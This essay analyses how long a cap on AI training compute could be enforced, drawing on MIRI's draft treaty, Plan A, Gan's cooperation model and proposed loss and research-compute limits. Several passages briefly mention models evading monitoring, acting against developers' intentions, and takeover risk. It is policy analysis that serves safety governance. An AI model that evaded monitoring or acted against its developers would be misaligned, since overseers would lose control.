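An authority that is uncertain about D and U should plan for less time than the central estimate. Suppose its estimates of both are uncertain by a factor of ten (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and the errors are independent. At the threefold rate, the median lifetime is still 4.8 years, but there is a 10% chance that the cap fails within 1.9 years. An authority that accepts no more than that risk has less than two years to do whatever it wanted the time for. The tenfold errors are invented, but the range of proposed limits suggests they are not too large.

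### If methods stop improving

The formula assumes that the compute requirement keeps falling at a constant rate. It can't fall forever, since a model needs some minimum amount of computation to learn a given skill from a given amount of data. Call this floor F. Once methods reach it, the gap closes only through the growth of unmonitored compute, and the lifetime becomes:

T = ln(F/U) / ln h

With F = 10^24, U = 10^23 and h = 1.4, the cap lasts 6.8 years, however quickly methods reach the floor. With F = 10^25, it lasts 13.7 years. If the hidden stock doesn't grow, a cap lasts indefinitely as long as the floor is above U.

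At the threefold rate, the requirement and the violator's capacity meet at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A floor below that would not extend the time a cap could be enforced, because the requirement would fall to the violator's capacity before it reached the floor.

Nobody knows the minimum training compute needed for any dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, but they add that this holds for current algorithms and could change. An authority therefore has no good reason to count on a minimum high enough to keep the cap enforceable.

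### Whether a cap needs limits on research

Barnett's *The Closing Window* treats better methods as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It distinguishes two problems. The first is that it may become possible to train a dangerous model within the legal limit, so the authority has to lower the cap. The second is that training may come to need so little compute that it fits on small clusters nobody monitors. The first problem arises when the legal margin runs out, and the second when the lifetime T ends.

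In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. If reaching the ceiling takes 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin, which lasts 4.2 years at the threefold rate. If U is 10^23, unmonitored compute is enough to reach the ceiling after 4.8 years, so lowering the limit once the margin is gone would extend the cap by only about seven months.

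Barnett also rates 15 ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms, new types of AI, longer reasoning, the training or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips, distributed training, failed limits on research, society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | Flaws in chip monitoring, refusal to accept inspections, weak enforcement, political influence of AI companies |

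A fall in D is almost permanent, because nobody can take back a published method. A rise in U is easier to undo, at least in principle, since inspectors may find hidden chips later and old chips wear out. A government that starts tracking chips a year late can therefore undo some of the resulting rise in U, but it can't reverse the fall in D from that year's progress in methods.

Barnett's most far-reaching claim is that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He bases this on estimates that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With a thousandfold gap, however, the formula gives a longer period, 1.6 years even at the 60-fold rate. For a cap to fail within six months at the sixfold rate, the gap would have to be less than threefold.

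Gaps that small are possible, though. A state that could hide 10,000 H100s could start training at the ceiling after only seven to ten months. Barnett's claim is also about AI progress in general, which a compute cap doesn't stop even while it holds. At the sixfold rate, a run of the permitted size after six months is equivalent to one with about 2.4 times as much compute at the start, so legal models keep improving. "A few months" is therefore a fair estimate of how soon progress under a cap would become noticeable, but it is too pessimistic about how long a well-monitored cap with a distant ceiling could hold.

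For longer periods, the formula supports Barnett. The next table assumes that the gap starts at a thousandfold and that hidden compute grows 1.4-fold a year. For each length of cap, it gives the fastest progress in methods at which the cap could still hold.

| Desired lifetime | Fastest tolerable yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.1× |
| 5 years | 2.8× |
| 10 years | 1.4× |
| 20 years | 1.01× |

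A cap could be enforced for three years if training methods keep improving at the usual rate. Enforcing it for ten years would require progress to slow to the lowest rate that seems plausible under a cap, and twenty years would require progress to stop almost completely. The draft treaty allows for a wait of decades, so its Article VIII restricts research as well as training.

Barnett counted how many past innovations a limit on compute would have prevented, and found that a cap would probably not produce such a slowdown by itself. Limits on research may not work alone either. Forethought considers scale-dependent methods moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic progress would be ineffective without also restricting compute. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

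An authority would also have trouble telling when it could no longer enforce the cap. Barnett sees no clear threshold, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. The formula has the same weakness, since D is unknown until someone reaches the ceiling and U consists of chips that the authority has not found. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, because an authority that waited for a clear signal might not act until after the cap had failed.

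### When the parties stop cooperating

An agreement can collapse while inspectors can still detect violations, because its members may decide that adequate monitoring costs too much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that both halt work on more capable AI. The follower starts six months behind, and if it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. It would need 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

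Less time to respond means that monitoring has to be more intensive. In Gan's model, the agreement holds only if some level of monitoring m satisfies both halves of this condition:

ξ / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η

m is the expected number of detections per month if a country cheats, and w is the number of months the other country has to respond. ξ measures the temptation to cheat. C is what a country gets from cooperating, R is what it gets from an open race, and η is the price of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most the countries will pay for. In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383 and the right side is 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months.

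Gan chose the values of C, R and η for illustration and does not present the date as an estimate of a treaty's lifetime. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement, and if it costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would be overtaken but still reach the most advanced level first.

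The mechanism is more convincing than the date. It works even if the agreement stops complying members from doing any capability research, because chips keep accumulating. It also makes deterrence weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would escape timely detection 68% of the time. The threat of losing the benefits of cooperation would still deter it from cheating, provided that it values those benefits as much as the model assumes.

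### How much time is enough

A lifetime of three to five years is a failure if the purpose is to prevent dangerous AI permanently. It could be a success if people use the time to make such AI safe. The same model by Gan gives an idea of how much a few years could be worth:

| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, both countries race | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
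| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

On these figures, most of the benefit comes in the first two years, and a cap that failed after four would still provide nearly all of it. The danger falls steeply because each year of safety research during the pause is assumed to multiply the danger at every later level of capability by 0.36, so three years reduce it to under 5% of what it would otherwise be. Gan derived this rate from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, rather than from any measurement. If safety research were half as productive, three years would reduce the danger only to about 21%.

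The figures also assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the most advanced level, for example because it can then protect the world from other AI systems. If the second country's programme remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%. The pause then barely reduces the risk, mainly because the second country in the model does much less to make its systems safe, and safety research in one country helps little if the other ignores the results.

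Plan A relies on a longer delay. It would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. As Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, developers would keep improving AI under supervision until the mid-2030s and then stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems would work on AI safety inside guarded data centres, while people and other AI systems checked what they did.

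This approach allows more safety work per year than a cap near today's level. A higher ceiling also takes more compute to reach, and by the formula, a tenfold increase in D adds 1.6 years at the threefold rate. But the permitted models would be more dangerous, and anyone who used them to improve training methods would again shorten the time the cap could be enforced.

Alexander expects hidden projects to take longer than the formula implies. Plan A's designers estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Part of the difference arises because gaining a decisive advantage is harder than reaching a fixed ceiling. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

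Alexander accepts that such an agreement becomes impossible once academic hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, and suggests using the time it provides within a few decades. Current trends would allow far less time. A university cluster of 600 chips can perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. If methods improved threefold a year and the university kept upgrading its chips, training a model at the ceiling would have to take about 10^37 FLOP today to stay out of the university's reach for 20 years. A delay of decades is realistic only if progress in methods slows to a small fraction of its present rate.

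*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, which supports the plan, argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the length of a slowdown, and that the collapse of the agreement is a bigger risk than secret projects. Agreements can vary widely in how long they last. In Alexander's examples, the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms lasted for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

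If an agreement collapses, the delay can make what follows more abrupt. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A breakdown would then start an uncontrolled race on far more hardware than exists today.

Under a plain compute cap, training methods would keep improving and the stock of chips would keep growing. Over 4.8 years at the threefold rate, methods become about 200 times as efficient, and a chip stock that grows 2.6-fold a year becomes about 100 times as large. A developer with a constant share of the world's chips could then do a training run with about 20,000 times as much effective compute as before the cap. Lower demand for chips under the cap would reduce that figure, but the first large runs after the cap ended could still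 skip several generations of models, which safety researchers would never have had a chance to study.

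## Ways to make a cap last longer

Four quantities determine how long an authority can enforce a cap: the compute needed to reach the ceiling (D), the largest run a violator could hide (U), how fast D falls each year (g) and how fast U grows each year (h). The table starts from the earlier example, in which D starts at a thousand times U, D falls threefold a year and U grows 1.4-fold a year. It then changes one quantity at a time.

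| Change | Policy that aims at it | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.8 |
| Methods improve at half the speed | Limits on research or on compute for research | 7.8 |
| Hidden compute stops growing | Registration of all new chips | 6.3 |
| The largest hidden run is half as big | Inspection of smaller clusters | 5.3 |
| The danger starts at ten times the compute | Defences against weaker dangerous models | 6.4 |
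| All four | | 18 |

Adding up the separate gains would give only about 11 years. Combining the measures gives more time because widening the gap by a given factor adds more years when methods improve slowly and hidden compute grows slowly.

### Lower limits and a ban on some research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, is meant to hold down U, g and h together. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before a monitored run, the developer must hand over the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

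A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is meant to stop developers from improving them much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights, so nobody can recall them. The limit would not stop distillation. In the DeepSeek example, turning a published model with 32 billion weights into a reasoning model took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount at which a developer would have to report training.

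Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A small group could therefore complete half of a forbidden run in a year without being inspected. The drafters consider lowering the threshold to 8 chips, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Halving U adds only about six months to the cap's lifetime.

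The head of the treaty's technical body could lower any of these limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Such speed would be needed mainly after sudden discoveries, since steady progress at the threefold rate reduces the compute requirement by less than 10% in a month. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would require lowering the limit from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at once.

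Article VIII is meant to prevent such discoveries. It restricts research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread over many sites, on the manufacture of AI chips, and on the design of more efficient ones. It also bans funding, teaching or publishing work that the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

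If a ban held improvement in methods to 1.2-fold a year and hidden compute grew 1.1-fold a year, the cap in the example would last 25 years. But a single discovery as large as the Transformer would then shorten the cap by seven years, compared with about 17 months at the threefold rate. The ban therefore has to prevent rare, large discoveries as well as slow the ordinary ones.

### Verifying that nobody does the research

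Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Under their plan, American and Chinese officials would interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would also protect whistleblowers. Training runs in the monitored band could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of illegal research.

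This relies mostly on watching people, because monitoring chips reveals little. In Barnett's count of past innovations, about half would have been possible with eight H100s, and the treaty exempts clusters of 16. If a researcher tests an idea on such a cluster and never submits it for an approved run, inspectors can find out only from colleagues.

AI models that do research are a bigger gap in the draft treaty. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance the field, so they focused on preventing new training and expected to let old models keep running. METR now credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Under the treaty, existing models could keep working on training methods unless inspectors also checked what users asked them to do. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring would be more intrusive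 and might become impossible as models improve.

The main objection in principle to restricting research is that it limits scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". The closest precedent for such restrictions is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. Whether that violates the right to free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. A voluntary precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to give up certain genetic experiments. Neither fits AI well, since companies and universities around the world already have the relevant knowledge and a strong commercial reason to extend it.

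One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed going further, by limiting knowledge of advanced AI to researchers with security clearance and punishing anyone who passed it on. Someone warned in reply that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' claims about safety. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient training method, since each could then use it in secret. Such secrecy would keep a method from universities and small firms, but not from the two states best able to hide a large training run.

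### Plan A and the growth of legal compute

Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes a different approach to hidden projects: chip production continues while regulators hold back new training methods. This is because a hidden project can use a new method as soon as someone publishes it, but can't get chips that way. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. If legal compute grows 2.6-fold a year and hidden compute 1.4-fold, the legal projects' advantage in compute nearly doubles each year.

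This matters because the designers expect a hidden project to be large. They estimate that a Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the project later. These figures come from their supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions.

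At 40% utilisation, that many chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, so a ceiling fixed at that level would fail to constrain such a project from the start. Under Plan A, the project would stay behind its legal rivals only while they keep advancing. Once models stop improving under the plan in the mid-2030s, the ceiling is fixed, and hidden projects can catch up by using everything the legal ones have published.

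A cap could last longer if developers favoured training methods that work only in large runs. AI Futures Project lists this as an open question, reasoning that such methods would help legal projects but be of little use to hidden ones. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the difference could be large, since a decade of new methods cut the compute needed for big runs by a factor of thousands, but for very small runs by a factor of only about 20. Favouring such methods would help against universities and small firms, but a state with 1.5 million hidden chips could carry out runs large enough to benefit from them too.

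Tom Davidson of Forethought made the most damaging criticism of Plan A, the "dry tinder" argument that a collapse of the deal would free a huge stock of chips for an uncontrolled race. In response, AI Futures Project suggests a variant that would mainly limit compute instead of methods, which it considers easier to enforce. A participant in the discussion of the announcement called this variant "Plan A*" and thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

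By the lifetime formula, a thousandfold gap lasts that long only if g × h is between 1.26 and 1.58 a year. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven burst of progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A sixfold slowdown would bring g down from 3 to 1.2. If the amount of research labour stays the same, Greenblatt's formula from earlier gives a slowdown of only 2.8 times, which would bring g down to about 1.5.

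| Effect of a tenfold cut in research compute | Lifetime if hidden compute grows 1.4-fold a year | Lifetime if it does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 2.8 times slower | 9.5 years | 18 years |
| Progress 6 times slower | 13 years | 38 years |

The claim that a cap could last 15 to 30 years is therefore plausible if governments can both cut compute severely and keep chips from leaking into hidden projects. If chips do leak, the cap would last less than 15 years even on the more optimistic estimate. The drawbacks would also be much greater than those of Plan A, because everyone who uses AI, including safety researchers, would have far fewer chips.

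### The argument over Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 made backslashN doubt that inspectors could watch every cluster able to use Plan A's published methods. In the same thread, 2001zhaozhao argued that a pause could not last as long as the designers thought, because frontier models take less compute than outsiders had believed, which lowers D, and better methods seem easier to find, which raises g. Plan A's rule that developers must share their methods would make those better methods available to hidden projects.

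Nesov replied that the more dangerous capabilities may need much larger runs. He guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier guess. For a ceiling fixed at the level of such a model, a fourfold error in D shortens the cap's lifetime by about a year at the threefold rate.

Which of them is right depends on the violator. A firm with 320 hidden H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Nesov's figure is 1,500 times that, and better methods and chips would take about five years to close the gap. The covert state project in the designers' own estimate could complete a run as large as Nesov's figure in a month. Nesov's reply is therefore reassuring about small actors for some years, but backslashN's worry applies to a state even if the dangerous capabilities take 15 times as much compute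 as the figure that prompted it.

### Replacing the compute threshold

Other critics want to regulate more than training compute. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and methods applied after the main training run can add a lot of ability for little compute. She recommended thresholds that adjust to current models, combined with other measures of risk.

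Hooker criticizes thresholds that trigger scrutiny, such as the EU's, and her remedy suits those better than it suits a cap, which has to fall as methods improve. MIRI's treaty drafters would also rather limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it.

OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which would come closer to limiting capability than a cap on compute does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects new transformative abilities once loss on OpenAI's scale falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He gives a better way to monitor what models are thinking as an example of a milestone that developers should reach before crossing a limit.

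Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit doesn't have to be lowered as training methods improve, because it still applies when a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

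It could also take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and a little over 13 months at the new one. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, so part of the change could be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested.

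### Objections to a loss limit

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, accepts loss as a research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists more examples from Kaplan's data. OpenAI's o3 has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149 on the capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 scores lower, at 137.

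Developers could also cheat easily by changing the training so that measured loss gets worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. Loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something in the test text, so a model that can never write the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, even if it were otherwise extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether a new training objective or an unusual dataset was meant to raise the measured loss.

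Comparing models from different companies is another problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token and would bring them closer to a shared limit. OpenAI employees answered that regulators could easily adjust for this. This is the easiest of the objections to address, because using a common test set and measuring loss per character would remove most of the difference.

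Kaplan's last objection is that if regulators limit only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same reply that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

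Larsen and colleagues, who belong to the group behind Plan A, share most of these concerns. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They still support the proposal as a start, because an imperfect standard could be amended later and any delay has some value. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but have developers also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

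A loss limit does little to constrain small actors. It is a voluntary rule for companies that already publish or share their measurements, and an inspector outside the building cannot measure a hidden model's loss. The limit leaves D, U and h unchanged. If compliant companies keep discovering methods that they are not allowed to use in a full-scale run, a leak or theft could give a violator several years of progress at once. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

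### Limiting the compute spent on research

A limit on research compute avoids that build-up by slowing the discoveries themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 each AI company use at most 15% of its compute to make models more capable. The limit would cover training, experiments, data preparation and any use of AI models for these purposes. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, detect misuse and study safety.

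Enforcement would begin with each company logging every job on its chips, including the user, the purpose and the number of chip-hours. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to draw, since much safety research also makes models more useful, and they count such mixed work as capabilities research.

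Part of this already exists at Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems to monitor such figures. Until evaluators have that access, the public has to trust the company's own accounting.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research before the limit, so a 15% limit would cut that share by a factor of 4.3. Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about half as fast if the amount of research labour stayed the same. If the slowdown lasted, the cap in the opening example would hold for 7.8 years instead of 4.8.

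The slowdown from limiting research to 15% of a company's compute would not last if companies kept buying chips at the present rate. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. After one year of such growth, 15% of its compute would be nearly as much as 64% was at the start. The limit would therefore set research back by about a year, and Larsen and Dean estimate the same delay. A lasting slowdown would need a limit on the amount of research compute, or a share that shrinks every year.

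Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare a stronger agreement. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, nevertheless prefers this approach to any limit on models. His second choice is a mandatory wait before companies may use a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar proposal that companies keep their newest models out of AI research for a set number of days.

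Limiting the compute that leading AI companies use for research also slows the fall in training costs for universities and small firms, which get many of their savings by copying what those companies discover. Only a handful of companies need auditors. The effect is weaker for ideas that a small laboratory can find by itself, and it depends on all of the few largest developers taking part, including the Chinese ones.

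### Accepting the spread and building defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong long-term policy against misuse. She calls the time before a new capability spreads widely an "adaptation buffer", similar to Heim and Pilz's critical period, and says governments should use it to make society harder to harm.

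A compute cap only partly fits this idea, because defenders can't study a model that the cap prevents anyone from training. But much useful work doesn't require such a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can store protective equipment, and programmers can use permitted models to repair old software.

Better defences allow a higher ceiling. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help an amateur cause an epidemic, and defences make that help useless. If the next serious danger appears only at 10^27 FLOP, an authority can raise the ceiling tenfold and gain 1.6 years at the threefold rate. To stay ahead indefinitely, defenders would have to deal with every danger in another tenfold range of compute every 1.6 years, or about every 13 months at the sixfold rate.

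Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can keep up with AI-enabled attacks. They expect at least one AI-enabled technology, perhaps biological weapons, to make attacks cheap and defence infeasible. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they may in computer security, attackers could have capable models before all the critical systems are repaired. Their greatest concern is a superintelligent model that nobody controls, and screening DNA orders would do little to prevent or contain one.

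Of all these responses, defence works best against a large number of small actors, because nobody has to find them. A vaccine or a software patch works as well against ten thousand attackers as against ten, if they all try the same kind of attack. But protection has to reach hospitals, water companies and small businesses, and each of those can be as slow to act as the authority's inspectors. Plan A would rely on such defences in the mid-2030s. AI Futures Project refers to a "$100T defense plan" against biological attacks, computer attacks and manipulation by AI, but still lists writing that plan as future work.
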